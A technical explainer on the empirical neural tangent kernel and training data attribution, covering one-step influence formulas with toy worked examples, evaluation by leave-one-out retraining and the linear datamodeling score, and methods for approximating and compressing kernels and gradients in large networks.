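# The empirical neural tangent kernel and per-sample influence: tracing a trained network's predictions to its training examples

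## Tangent kernels, influence and how attributions are checked

Training data attribution scores each training example by how much it contributed to a trained model's behaviour on a given input, called the query. If a classifier labels a photograph of a husky "wolf", or a language model gives the wrong birthplace for a painter, attribution methods try to find which of the thousands or billions of training examples led to that answer. Researchers use the scores to find mislabelled or poisoned data, debug models, choose which data to keep and, more recently, work out what a rights holder might be owed.

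The ideal way to measure a training example's influence is to retrain the network without it and see what changes. For large models, this takes so much compute that it can rarely be done more than a few times. Much of the field therefore uses calculus to estimate the effect instead. Networks learn in small steps, and a step taken on one example also shifts the network's outputs for other inputs. The size of that shift depends on how far the two inputs pull the network's parameters in the same direction, which is what the empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK) measures.

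### Gradients, Jacobians and kernels

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which we write as a vector θ. Given an input x, the network computes one raw output, called a logit, for each class (or, in a language model, for each possible next token). The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

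The loss measures how wrong the network is on an example. Half the squared error, (f(x) − y)²/2, suits a network f that predicts a quantity y, while cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer, suits a classifier. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss changes as each parameter increases. Gradient descent moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction, scaled by the learning rate η.

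The gradient of the loss on an example depends on both how wrong the network is and how its outputs respond to its parameters. The Jacobian J_x contains only the output response. With C logits and P parameters, it is a C × P matrix whose row c is the gradient of logit c at input x with respect to the parameters. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls these rows tangent features. Given the parameter change in the next small training step, they determine how the logits at x will change.

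A kernel is a function that takes two inputs and returns their similarity, computed as an inner product of feature vectors (multiply matching entries, add up the results). Take the Jacobian rows as the features and the result is the eNTK:

K(x_q, x_i) = J_q J_i^T

Here x_q is the query and x_i is a training example. For a network with one output, the kernel value for this pair is a single number. For C outputs it is a C-by-C block, whose entry in row c and column d is the dot product of the gradient of logit c at the query and the gradient of logit d at the training example. A step that raises logit d on the training example tends to raise logit c on the query if this entry is positive, and to lower it if the entry is negative. Stacking the blocks for all pairs among N examples gives a square matrix with N times C rows. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao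 and colleagues, 2019) calls the kernel of a finite network "empirical" because it depends on the particular random draw of the parameters.

### What one training step does to another prediction

Take one gradient step on a training example (x_i, y_i). Write g_i for the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits at x_i. By the chain rule the parameters change by

Δθ = −η J_i^T g_i

and, to first order, the outputs at the query change by the query's Jacobian times that:

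Δf(x_q) ≈ J_q Δθ = −η K(x_q, x_i) g_i

For half the squared error, g_i is just f(x_i) − y_i, so

Δf(x_q) ≈ η K(x_q, x_i) (y_i − f(x_i))

The shift in the prediction at the query is the learning rate times the similarity of the two inputs times the error on the training example. If the network already fits the example, the error is zero and the step doesn't change the prediction at the query, however similar the two inputs are.

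Classifiers need one more factor. With softmax and cross-entropy, g_i is the vector p(x_i) of predicted probabilities minus a vector e_i that has a 1 at the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The formula above then gives the change in the logits. To get the change in the probabilities, multiply by the derivative of softmax at the query, A(x_q) = diag(p) − p p^T, where p is the probability vector at the query:

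Δp(x_q) ≈ η A(x_q) K(x_q, x_i) (e_i − p(x_i))

Guo, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *lpNTK*, derive this in full and show that the neglected part is of order η². The softmax factor can hide a training example's influence when the network is confident. With two classes, its diagonal entries equal p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. The same change in the logits therefore moves the probability about 1/25 as much when p is 0.99, which is a good reason to measure influence on a logit instead of a probability.

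A network small enough to do by hand shows how good the approximation is. Let f(x) = b a x, with two parameters a = 1 and b = 2, so that f(x) = 2x. The derivative with respect to a is bx, and with respect to b it is ax. The kernel is then

K(x, x') = (b² + a²) x x' = 5 x x'

Suppose the network now trains on x = 1, y = 3. It outputs 2, so the error is 1. With η = 0.1, the formula gives a rise of 0.1 × 10 × 1 = 1.00 at x = 2. The actual step moves a to 1.2 and b to 2.1, so their product is 2.52 and the output at x = 2 goes from 4 to 5.04, a rise of 1.04. The extra 0.04 is the product of the two parameter changes (0.2 × 0.1) times the input, a second-order term that the formula omits. The step also changes the kernel to (1.2² + 2.1²) x x' = 5.85 x x', so the next step on the same example would need a new calculation.

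With a learning rate ten times smaller, the formula gives 0.1000 and the true value is 0.1004. The error is a hundred times smaller, as expected for an error of order η².

The same toy network also shows that influence in this sense depends on the parameters, not just on the function they compute. With a = 4 and b = 0.5, the network still computes 2x on every input, but its kernel is 16.25 x x', and the same training step should raise the output at x = 2 by about 3.25 instead of 1.00.

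### The infinite-width kernel and the linearised model

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) named the kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, which develops a theory of very wide networks. They considered fully connected networks, scaled each layer's contribution by one over the square root of its width, and let the hidden layers grow infinitely wide. In this limit, the kernel at random initialisation converges to a fixed function that depends on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the initial parameters, but not on the random draw. The kernel then stays constant during training, provided the nonlinearity is smooth enough and the total training signal is bounded.

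This limiting kernel, the infinite-width NTK, differs from the eNTK in its C-by-C block. At infinite width the block is a single number times the identity matrix, so changing one logit does not change the others. In the trained finite networks that Guo and colleagues examined, the off-diagonal entries were usually non-zero and many were negative. The infinite-width kernel is also fixed before training starts, so it contains nothing that the network has learned. An attribution method for an actual network therefore has to use the eNTK, computed at a chosen point in training.

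Why does width hold the kernel still? Because more units share the work, and each needs to move less. Widen the toy network to 100 units, f(x) = (1/10) Σ b_j a_j x, with every a_j = 1, with b_j = 2 for 55 of the units and b_j = −2 for the other 45. This network also computes 2x, and its kernel is also 5 x x'. Take the same step and compare:

| Network | η | Predicted rise at x = 2 | True rise | Kernel after the step |
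|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 5.85 x x' |
| 1 unit | 0.01 | 0.1000 | 0.1004 | 5.08 x x' |
| 100 units | 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.0004 | 5.0085 x x' |

The output moves as far as before, while the kernel moves a hundred times less. Jacot and colleagues describe the same pattern in real networks, where the change in each hidden activation shrinks with width but the changes together remain large enough for the lower layers to learn. Lee and colleagues measured the relative change in the kernel in networks with three hidden layers, trained for about 131,000 steps on 128 handwritten digits from MNIST. In their theory, this change is at most proportional to one over the square root of the width. The measured change fell faster, closer to one over the width, as in the toy example.

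If the Jacobian never changes, the network behaves like its own first-order Taylor expansion, known as the linearised model:

f_lin(x) = f_0(x) + J_0(x) (θ − θ_0)

Here θ_0 is the point of expansion, and f_0 and J_0 are the outputs and Jacobian there. The model is linear in the parameters but usually not in the input, so it can still represent complicated functions. In the one-unit toy, f_lin(x) = 2x + 2x Δa + x Δb, and the training step takes its output at x = 2 to exactly 5.00, the figure that the kernel formula gave. For squared loss, Lee and colleagues solve the whole training run in closed form. If the kernel matrix K(X, X) over the training set X can be inverted, the linearised model ends at

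f_lin(x_q) = f_0(x_q) + K(x_q, X) K(X, X)^(−1) (y − f_0(X))

The linearised model is attractive for attribution because linear algebra can give the effect of removing a training example, without retraining. Zhao describes the model as a comparison system for the real network, which seems right. The computed effect is exact for the linearised model, but it applies to the network only to the extent that the two stay close, which depends on how much the kernel changes in practice. The network can also be expanded around its final parameters instead of its initial ones, which gives a different linearised model whose Jacobian incorporates the learned features.

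### Leave-one-out retraining

The one-step formula follows directly from calculus, but an attribution score is less certain because it covers a run of thousands of steps. The obvious test is whether the top-ranked examples seem relevant. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, accept this as a sanity check but consider it subjective and unreliable, since two images can look alike without one having much influence on how the model treats the other. A serious test requires either retraining the model or using an example whose role is already known.

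The most direct test of an attribution method is to delete one training example, retrain, and record how the prediction changes. The example's leave-one-out effect is the prediction with it minus the prediction without it, so a positive value means the example raised the prediction. An evaluator computes these effects for many examples and correlates them with the method's scores.

Measuring the effect of deleting each example this way requires one retraining per example. The software library *dattri* (2024) supplies 5,000 retrained models for each of two MNIST benchmark settings, and these are small models. Training the finished network a little longer without the example is quicker, but according to *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), this may measure the effect of the extra training more than the effect of the deletion, especially if the network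 had not converged.

Noise is a worse problem than the amount of computation required. Training starts from random parameters and visits the data in random order, so two runs on identical data give different networks. One example out of thousands usually changes the network less than this randomness does. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) traces the noise in the supposed ground truth to initialisation and batch composition in particular, and recommends treating attribution scores as distributions.

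Averaging over many training runs can reveal the effect of removing an example even when noise hides it in single runs. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), a small network learned to predict a property of concrete from tabular data. Its output on a given query followed nearly the same distribution whichever example was missing, and the correlation between predicted and measured effects was close to zero. Agreement appeared when the experimenters instead compared means over a large number of random seeds. The quantity to estimate is therefore the expected leave-one-out effect over training randomness, which *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) likens to the average treatment effect in a clinical trial. Estimating it takes many more training runs. To check 50 examples from a set of 1,024 text sequences, the experiment in *LoRIF*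 (2026) trained one full model and 50 reduced ones for each of 50 seeds, a total of 2,550 runs. Within a seed, the full and reduced runs shared their initial parameters and data order, which removes some of the noise.

Leave-one-out retraining can establish the causal effect of a single example under a given training recipe, but once averaged over fresh seeds, it no longer describes the particular network that someone wanted explained. It can also miss the influence of duplicated examples. If the toy network is trained to convergence on two copies of the example x = 1, y = 3, it ends at f(x) = 3x and outputs 6 at x = 2. It ends there with either copy removed, too, so each copy has a leave-one-out effect of zero, even though the first step on either would have raised the output by about 1. With both removed, the output stays at 4, so the two copies together account for everything the network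 learned.

### The linear datamodeling score

When deleting one training example changes a prediction too little to detect, researchers can delete many at once. Park and colleagues' linear datamodeling score (LDS), now the standard measure of attribution quality, takes this approach.

1. Draw m random subsets of the training set, each holding the same fraction of the examples.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output on the query.
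3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples in it. This sum is the method's prediction of that output.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the m predictions and the m actual outputs, then average over queries.

Rank correlation measures the agreement between two orderings and runs from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). LDS uses Spearman's rho, which is the ordinary correlation applied to ranks instead of values. Kendall's tau, an alternative, counts the pairs that both orderings place the same way, subtracts the pairs they place oppositely, and divides by the total number of pairs. Suppose four subsets have predicted ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and actual ranks 1, 3, 2, 4. Spearman's rho is 0.8, and Kendall's tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Because the two coefficients are on different scales, a tau from one experiment cannot be compared directly with a rho from another.

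Park and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 retrained models are enough, and the same models can be used for every query and every method. A high LDS is good evidence that the scores predict what happens when large random parts of the data are removed.

A low LDS is harder to read. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, identify three distortions: training noise in the retrained outputs, randomness in the attribution method itself, and a bias from using few subsets. The first pulls the score towards zero by a known amount. If λ is the variance due to training noise divided by the variance due to the choice of subset, and the evaluator averages R retrainings per subset, then (for the version of LDS that uses ordinary correlation)

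measured score = noise-free score / √(1 + λ/R)

Their median estimates of λ are 3.43 for a small image classifier on the CIFAR-10 photographs, 0.19 for the language model BERT on the question-answering task QNLI, and 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. With these values and the customary five retrainings, the formula gives about 0.77 on CIFAR-10 and 0.98 on QNLI for scores that match the expected outputs perfectly. A published 0.4 on images is therefore not directly comparable to a published 0.4 on text. As few as two retrainings per subset are enough to estimate the noise and divide out its effect, but most published figures predate this correction.

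Some limits of the LDS would remain even with unlimited computing power. Because it uses rank correlation, it ignores magnitude, so multiplying every score by ten leaves it unchanged. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* warns that one greatly inflated score can distort the sums for every subset that contains it, even if the other scores are accurate. A good result for large groups also doesn't show that any individual score is accurate. In the experiments in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, the LDS dropped significantly when each subset left out only one example.

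The most fundamental limit is the assumption, stated in the library *Bergson* (2026), that removing a group of training examples has roughly the same effect as removing each member alone and summing the effects. This fails for the duplicates in the toy network, and Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) give a cleaner example in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*. Suppose a model succeeds exactly when its training data includes group 1 or 2 and also group 3 or 4. By symmetry, each of the four groups has a Shapley value of one quarter, which is its contribution averaged over all orders of adding the groups. Summing these values gives a prediction of one half for every pair of groups, but four of the six pairs succeed and two fail. The Shapley values are exact, yet the LDS over these pairs is undefined, because it is a rank correlation and the predictions are all equal.

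Additive predictions work well for random subsets of ordinary image data. Park and colleagues report that linear predictors fitted directly to thousands of retrained models correlate highly with the true outputs. Additive predictions do less well on tasks that chain several facts together. On a reasoning task with eight groups of training data, Heidari and colleagues fitted a predictor that allows for interactions, and it reached a rank correlation of 0.738 with the retrained outcomes. When they reduced the same predictor to one score per group, the correlation fell to 0.386. In a separate arithmetic experiment, they trained on all 256 combinations of eight groups. For the longest sums, even the best additive prediction left about 66% of the variance in accuracy unexplained at one stage of training, and about 22% at the end. These tasks are small, and the first was designed to contain strong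 interactions, so the numbers should not be applied to language models in general. The results do show that a low LDS can come from the additive format rather than from the scores.

### Retrieval of planted examples

For a model too large to retrain hundreds of times, neither check is available. Evaluators can instead put something into the training data and see whether the method finds it. In an older variant, they flip the labels of some training examples, rank all examples by self-influence (the effect of an example on the model's prediction for that same example), and check whether the flipped ones rank highest. This is a fair test of whether a method is useful for cleaning data, but Park and colleagues caution that such tests may depend too much on the details of the task.

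In the variant for language models, researchers plant facts in the training data. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns a certain value. The model could not have learned these facts from any other text, so the source of a correct answer is known. They then queried each fact in a format absent from the training documents and computed Recall@N. If N documents teach a fact, Recall@N is the share of them that appear among the N highest-ranked documents.

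The design lets an experimenter change one property of the data at a time, and the results depend heavily on which property changes. With one document per fact, the kernel-based method TRAK had a recall of about 0.9. With fifty differently worded documents per fact, its recall fell below 0.1, while that of EK-FAC, a method based on the curvature of the loss, fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the query reduced TRAK's recall to nearly zero.

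High recall does not prove that a method has extracted anything from the network. BM25, a search formula from the 1990s that counts overlapping words and doesn't use the model, did well throughout because the invented names make the documents easy to find by word matching. *Under the Influence* (2026) raises a related concern that a pretraining document may score highly because of a feature that only tends to occur alongside the property of interest.

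The other reason is that recall and retraining measure different things. When fifty documents teach the same fact, deleting one of them probably changes almost nothing. A method that estimates leave-one-out effects faithfully would score each document near zero, where a little noise could scramble the ranking. The method would then have low recall, even though its estimates may be accurate. Recall also measures only whether a document ranks near the top, not how much it contributed. And the check works only for knowledge whose source the experimenter controls, which excludes most of what a language model learns in pretraining.

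## Computing the kernel for real networks

The toy network's kernel fits on one line because the network has one output and two parameters. A real classifier's kernel has one row for every combination of example and class. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10 classes, so the full eNTK has 500,000 rows and 250 billion entries. *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland, 2022) reports that storing them in double precision takes over 1.8 terabytes. Each entry is an inner product over all the network's parameters, and even a modest image classifier such as ResNet18 has about 11 million parameters. Storing all the Jacobians to compute those products would take another 22 terabytes in single precision.

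For a language model, C is the vocabulary size. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so the block for a single pair of predictions has about 2.5 billion entries. The model also makes one prediction for every token in a text, so computing a full eNTK over a training corpus is infeasible.

### Faster exact computation

The obvious method computes every Jacobian and multiplies them in pairs. If one forward pass takes time F, this takes time of order N C F + N² C² P, and the second term dominates. *Fast Finite Width Neural Tangent Kernel* (Novak, Sohl-Dickstein and Schoenholz, 2022) gives two ways to reduce this time without approximation.

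One method builds the block column by column. A backward pass at the training example gives the gradient of one logit. A forward-mode derivative at the query then gives the change in all the query's logits when the parameters move along that gradient. Repeating this for each logit costs N² C F. In a fully connected network, the cost of a forward pass, F, is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, P, so this method reduces the cost by about a factor of C. Convolutional networks gain less because they reuse each weight at many positions, which makes a forward pass expensive relative to the number of parameters.

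The other way uses the structure of the gradient. In a fully connected layer, the gradient of a logit with respect to the weight matrix is the outer product of a backpropagated signal δ and the layer's input h. The inner product of two such gradients splits into two short ones:

⟨δ h^T, δ' h'^T⟩ = (δ · δ') (h · h')

For a layer 1,000 units wide, two inner products of length 1,000 replace one of length a million. With this method, Novak and colleagues computed full 1,000-by-1,000 blocks for ImageNet classifiers, and in fully connected networks they could handle up to 64 times as many parameters before running out of memory. The method doesn't shrink the finished matrix, so large datasets also need a smaller kernel.

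### One number per pair

The pseudo-NTK replaces each C-by-C block with a single number. Add up the logits, s(x) = f_1(x) + … + f_C(x), and take the inner product of the gradients of the sum:

K_pseudo(x_q, x_i) = (1/C) ∇s(x_q) · ∇s(x_i)

This equals the sum of all C² entries of the block, divided by C. Computing it takes one backward pass per example instead of C, and the CIFAR-10 kernel shrinks by a factor of 100, to about 18 gigabytes.

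Mohamadi and colleagues prove that the approximation improves with width. They compare the true C-by-C block for a fixed pair of inputs with a block that has the pseudo-NTK value on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With high probability, the relative difference in Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) is at most of order 1/√n for layers of width n, so making the network four times wider halves the bound. The proof assumes a fully connected network with ReLU-type activations and the standard random initialisation of He and colleagues, and it applies only before training.

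That restriction matters because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The pseudo-NTK, which uses the sum of the logits, therefore measures similarity along the one direction in logit space that has no effect on a classifier's probabilities. This is not a problem when the output weights are random Gaussians, because the scaled sum has the same distribution as any single logit. After training, the directions are no longer interchangeable, and the theorem does not apply.

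The trace-NTK, studied by Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, adds up only the entries for matching outputs:

K_trace(x_q, x_i) = Σ_c K_cc(x_q, x_i)

The trace kernel takes as little memory as the pseudo-NTK but needs a separate gradient for every logit, so computing it takes time of order N C F + N² C P. If a two-class block has 3 in both diagonal entries and −2 in both others, the trace is 6, or 3 per class. The pseudo-NTK is (3 + 3 − 2 − 2)/2 = 1, because it also adds the off-diagonal entries, and the negative effects between classes cancel part of the positive effects within them. You can't tell from either number that raising one logit on the training example lowers the other at the query. At infinite width the off-diagonal entries vanish and the two kernels agree up to a factor of C.

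Engel and colleagues also divide by the size of the gradients, which turns the kernel into a cosine:

K_cos(x_q, x_i) = K_trace(x_q, x_i) / √(K_trace(x_q, x_q) K_trace(x_i, x_i))

Cosine normalisation adds almost no computation and prevents examples with very large gradients from topping every ranking, a problem that forced Hu, Melkonian and colleagues (2025), in *GraSS*, to filter error messages, ASCII codes and repetitive words out of a language model's results. But normalisation also discards useful information about gradient size. In the toy network, K(x, x') = 5 x x', so any two positive inputs have a cosine of exactly 1. With equal errors, a step on x = 10 moves the query's output ten times as far as a step on x = 1, but the normalised kernel gives both the same value. It is better suited to ranking examples by similarity than to predicting how far an output will move.

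### Random projection

The remaining problem is the length of the gradients. Random projection shortens each gradient by multiplying it by a k × P matrix R of random entries, either Gaussian or ±1, scaled by 1/√k. On average over R, the inner products stay the same. By the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, if k is of order log(n)/ε², then with high probability the projection preserves all distances between n vectors to within a factor of 1 ± ε. The required k doesn't depend on P, so for the same n and ε, the projected gradients need be no longer for a billion-parameter model than for a small one.

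The guarantee is weaker for small similarities. For two nearly perpendicular gradients, the typical error in the cosine is about 1/√k. Engel and colleagues use k = 10,240, which gives an error of about 0.01. An error that size barely changes a true cosine of 0.5, but it makes one of 0.005 hard to distinguish from zero. Methods that predict the effect of retraining multiply gradients by an inverse curvature matrix before comparing them, and Hu and colleagues point out that the lemma doesn't fully justify projection in that case.

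On a single A100 graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory, Engel and colleagues report these computing times:

| Network and data | Trace-NTK | Projected trace-NTK | Projected pseudo-NTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 389 hours | 1.12 hours | 7.4 minutes |
| BERT-base, CoLA | 1,200 hours | 22 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 21-layer convolutional network, poisoned CIFAR-10 | 50 hours | 9.3 minutes | 1 minute |

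The gap between the last two columns is about as large as the formulas predict. The projected trace-NTK takes nine times as long to compute as the projected pseudo-NTK on the ten-class image data, and about twice as long on CoLA, which has two classes (grammatical and ungrammatical). The same scaling would make the trace-NTK infeasible for a model that chooses among 50,000 tokens.

The gap between the first two columns is much larger than the operation counts can explain. Ordinary dense projection takes N C k P operations, against N² C P for the unprojected inner products, so it should be faster by a factor of N/k. That factor is about 5 for CIFAR-10, but the measured speed-up is nearly 350. CoLA has only about 8,500 training sentences, fewer than k, so projection should not be faster there at all, but the measured speed-up is over 3,000. Memory is probably part of the explanation, as the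 projected Jacobians for ResNet18 fill about 20 gigabytes and fit on the processor. Software is another part, because the projected versions used optimised code from Park and colleagues, whereas Engel and colleagues now consider the layer-by-layer code behind their ResNet18 and BERT trace-NTK figures suboptimal. A better implementation could therefore take much less than 389 hours.

### Compressing the gradients of language models

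Attribution methods for language models usually avoid the vocabulary problem by differentiating the loss instead of the logits. By the same chain rule as in the one-step formula, the inner product of two loss gradients is

∇ℓ_q · ∇ℓ_i = g_q^T K(x_q, x_i) g_i

This score weights the eNTK block by the errors at the query and the training example. It takes only one backward pass per text, whatever the size of C. But it requires a target answer for the query, and it shrinks towards zero when the model already predicts that answer confidently.

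Projection then becomes a bottleneck itself. Even for ResNet18, a dense R with 10,240 rows would have over 100 billion entries. Hu and colleagues use two cheaper operations. A random mask keeps a random subset of the gradient's entries and discards the rest. A sparse projection adds each entry, with a random sign, to one randomly chosen slot of the output, so zero entries cost nothing, and single-example gradients contain many zeros. Their method GraSS masks first and then projects. They tested it inside TRAK, with 8,192 numbers per gradient, against a fast structured projection:

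| Compression | ResNet9 on images: LDS | Seconds | Music Transformer: LDS | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast structured projection | 0.475 | 81.9 | 0.401 | 269.9 |
| Sparse projection | 0.475 | 17.5 | 0.386 | 21.3 |
| GraSS (random mask) | 0.455 | 0.40 | 0.341 | 2.7 |
| Random mask alone | 0.424 | 0.13 | 0.147 | 0.52 |

GraSS is 200 times faster on images and loses 4% of the score. On music it is 100 times faster and loses 15%. Masking alone does surprisingly well on images but badly on music, and no theory yet predicts how well it will do on a new model.

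For large language models, the usual baseline is LoGRA, a 2024 method by Choe and colleagues. It uses the outer-product structure described above, projecting a layer's inputs and its backpropagated signals separately with two small matrices, so it never forms the full gradient. FactGraSS, the version of GraSS for layers with this structure, compressed gradients from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 2.7 times as fast as LoGRA. But computing, compressing and saving the gradients became only about 17% faster overall, because computing them takes most of the time. If the steps run one after another, the reported speeds imply that even instantaneous compression would make the whole stage only about 40% faster. On GPT-2 small, FactGraSS matched LoGRA's LDS (0.236 to 0.238, against 0.234). The evidence on Llama is much thinner, as it consists of examples the experimenters picked from the top ten results.

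Storage is the other bottleneck. *LoRIF* reports that LoGRA spends 96% of its query time loading saved gradients. It instead treats each layer's projected gradient as a matrix and approximates it by the product of a few columns and rows. At rank 1, a 256-by-256 matrix shrinks from 65,536 numbers to 512. A similar low-rank approximation reduces the memory for the curvature matrix. Using the saved space for a larger k improves accuracy more than using it to store extra columns.

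On GPT-2 small, LoRIF reached an LDS of 0.207 with 16.6 gibibytes of stored gradients, while LoGRA needed 143.7 gibibytes to reach 0.214. EK-FAC, which uses unprojected gradients, scored 0.394, compared with 0.343 for the best LoRIF setting, but it took 20 hours to answer 487 queries, while LoRIF took about five minutes. Projection therefore still reduces accuracy, but LoRIF makes repeated queries practical.

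At larger scales, the experiments measured how much one extra training step on the top-ranked examples raised the probability of the query's answer. For the seven-billion-parameter OLMo-3, LoRIF cut storage from 1,639 to 81 gibibytes and query time from 782 to 36 seconds, while the average rise fell from 0.55 to 0.50 percentage points. With 647 gibibytes of storage, the rise was 0.99 points. On the 70-billion-parameter Apertus, LoRIF achieved up to 2.2 times LoGRA's score. These experiments covered up to 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, far fewer than a pretraining corpus contains. Building the index still requires computing every training gradient once.

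*Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) avoids most of that pass by computing gradient cosines for a sample of texts and training a small text encoder to reproduce the rankings. The gradients come only from low-rank adapters, small trainable matrices added to the model. The encoder then scores new texts 18 to 35 times faster than LoGRA, depending on the size of the model that LoGRA uses. On a task of finding 66 toxic examples among 10,000, it scored 0.646 in area under the precision-recall curve, close to the 0.659 of LESS, which computes the gradients. But its accuracy drops significantly on kinds of text absent from its training. Because the encoder predicts influence from the text alone, it can reveal little about an unfamiliar dataset, where attribution is often most needed.

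### Kernel error and linearisation error

Every technique above trades computing resources against one kind of error, the difference between the computed kernel and the true inner products. An attribution score can also be wrong because it treats the network as linear in its parameters, and an exact kernel would not remove this error. The toy network's kernel is exact, for example, but the predicted rise was still slightly too small.

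One can isolate kernel error in a real network by comparing two linearised models that differ only in their kernel. Mohamadi and colleagues did this with 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images. As the network trained, the pseudo-NTK and the full eNTK diverged in norm and largest eigenvalue, but the predictions of the two regressions converged and were almost identical after 50 epochs. Kernel matrices can therefore match poorly and still give similar predictions, though nobody has explained why they did here. The pseudo-NTK regression was also usually more accurate on test images than the eNTK regression, but this does not make it better for attribution, which aims to reproduce the network's predictions, including its mistakes.

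Comparing a kernel model with the network itself exposes linearisation error. On all of CIFAR-10, Mohamadi and colleagues found that regression with the pseudo-NTK was more accurate when they computed the kernel from trained weights rather than initial ones. If the network had stayed close to its linearisation at initialisation, the initial kernel would have done about as well. Computing the kernel more precisely can also leave most of a mismatch. On ResNet18, removing the projection raised the Kendall's tau between the network and Engel and colleagues' kernel model only from 0.737 to 0.776.

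## First view: measure what one training step does to other predictions

The first approach to attribution studies how pairs of examples interact during learning. Its main attraction is that its claims cover only one small step, so the linearisation error is small. It needs only the kernel at the current parameters, so it works even if the kernel has changed during training or the whole network cannot be rewritten as a kernel machine. Anyone can check its answer by taking the step and measuring how the predictions change.

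One step is only a tiny part of training, so researchers have mostly used one-step effects to explain patterns in learning, such as why some examples are hard, why networks forget, and why fine-tuning on one kind of prompt changes the answers to another.

Two earlier measures of interaction between examples didn't use the full kernel block. Local elasticity compares how far a training step on one example moves the predictions for that example and for another. A network is locally elastic if the step barely changes its predictions for dissimilar inputs. Gradient stiffness is the alignment of two examples' loss gradients, which shows whether a step that lowers the loss on one also lowers it on the other. Since a loss gradient includes the error, stiffness depends on both how similar the two examples are and how wrong the network currently is about them.

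### Labels and signs

The labelled pseudo-NTK (lpNTK) of Guo and colleagues tries to separate the two. For C classes it is

lpNTK = (1/C) s(y_q)^T K(x_q, x_i) s(y_i)

where s(y) is a vector with +1 at the labelled class y and −1 everywhere else. These are the signs of the error e_y − p. The correct class always has a probability below 1, so its error is positive, and every other class has a negative error.

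The signs matter because a kernel entry only links two logits. The training example's label determines whether a step raises or lowers the first logit, and the query's label determines whether raising the second improves or worsens the prediction. In the two-class block used earlier, both diagonal entries are 3 and the others are −2. lpNTK is (3 + 3 + 2 + 2)/2 = 5 if the two examples have the same label and −5 if their labels differ. The pseudo-NTK is 1 in both cases.

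According to *Label-Aware Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020), a trained network's kernel depends on the training labels because training has changed the kernel. lpNTK also uses the labels of the two examples being compared, so it needs a label for the query. If the query is unlabelled, one can use the class one wants to explain.

The formula is also an inner product of two vectors, s(y)^T J_x/√C for each labelled example, and the angle between them gives three relations:

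- If the angle is acute, the examples are interchangeable, and learning one improves the prediction on the other.
- If it is close to a right angle, they are unrelated.
- If it is obtuse, they are contradictory, and learning one makes the other worse.

The formal definition of interchangeable is stricter. The projection of each gradient onto the other must be more than half the other gradient's length, so two gradients of very different lengths don't qualify even if they point the same way.

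### Leaving out the size of the errors

Guo and colleagues keep only the signs of the errors. They argue that a network soon fits large groups of similar examples, after which the errors on those examples are close to zero. A measure that included the size of the errors would make these examples look unrelated, although their gradients point the same way. This is a good argument if the aim is to find similar examples. But a step on an example that the network already fits changes almost nothing, so lpNTK no longer predicts what the next step will do.

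Dropping the sizes of the errors can also give the wrong sign. Suppose a ten-class dataset contains the same photograph twice, once labelled "cat" and once "dog", and the kernel block is a number k times the identity matrix, as it is at infinite width. The two sign vectors disagree at two classes and agree at the other eight, so lpNTK is (8 − 2)k/10 = 0.6k, and the photographs count as interchangeable. Early in training, when every class has a probability of 0.1, the actual errors are 0.9 at the labelled class and −0.1 elsewhere. The dot product of the two error vectors is 2 × (0.9 × −0.1) + 8 × 0.01 = −0.1, so the interaction is −0.1k. lpNTK has the wrong sign because it gives the eight small agreements the same weight per class as the two larger disagreements.

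With an identity block, lpNTK for such a pair is (C − 4)/C times k, which is negative only with fewer than four classes. Guo and colleagues' own illustration of a contradictory pair has two. The reason is visible if we split the sign vector into two parts (with **1** a vector of ones):

s(y) = 2(e_y − **1**/C) − (1 − 2/C) **1**

The first part is twice the error at uniform predictions. The second shifts all logits equally, which doesn't affect the probabilities, so lpNTK partly shares the pseudo-NTK's weakness. The negative off-diagonal entries of real kernel blocks can cancel this shift's contribution, so the problem is probably milder in practice. Still, Guo and colleagues found few contradictory pairs on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which they attribute partly to clean labels. The choice of sign vector may be another reason.

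When Guo and colleagues needed to predict actual changes in a network's output, they restored the sizes of the errors. Their forgetting experiment replaces the signs with the errors of a network that gives every class the same probability. Signs alone may be enough to group examples, but predicting the effect of a training step requires at least a rough estimate of how wrong the network is.

### Difficulty, forgetting and redundant examples

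If interactions matter, an example's difficulty should depend on what else is in the training set. Guo and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-18 and 4,096 CIFAR-10 images per class, defining an image's difficulty as its training loss summed over all epochs. They split the images into smaller sets, trained a network on each, and correlated each image's difficulty in its smaller set with its difficulty in the full set. The correlation was 0.86 with 1,024 images per class, 0.61 with 256, 0.284 with 64, and 0.037 with one.

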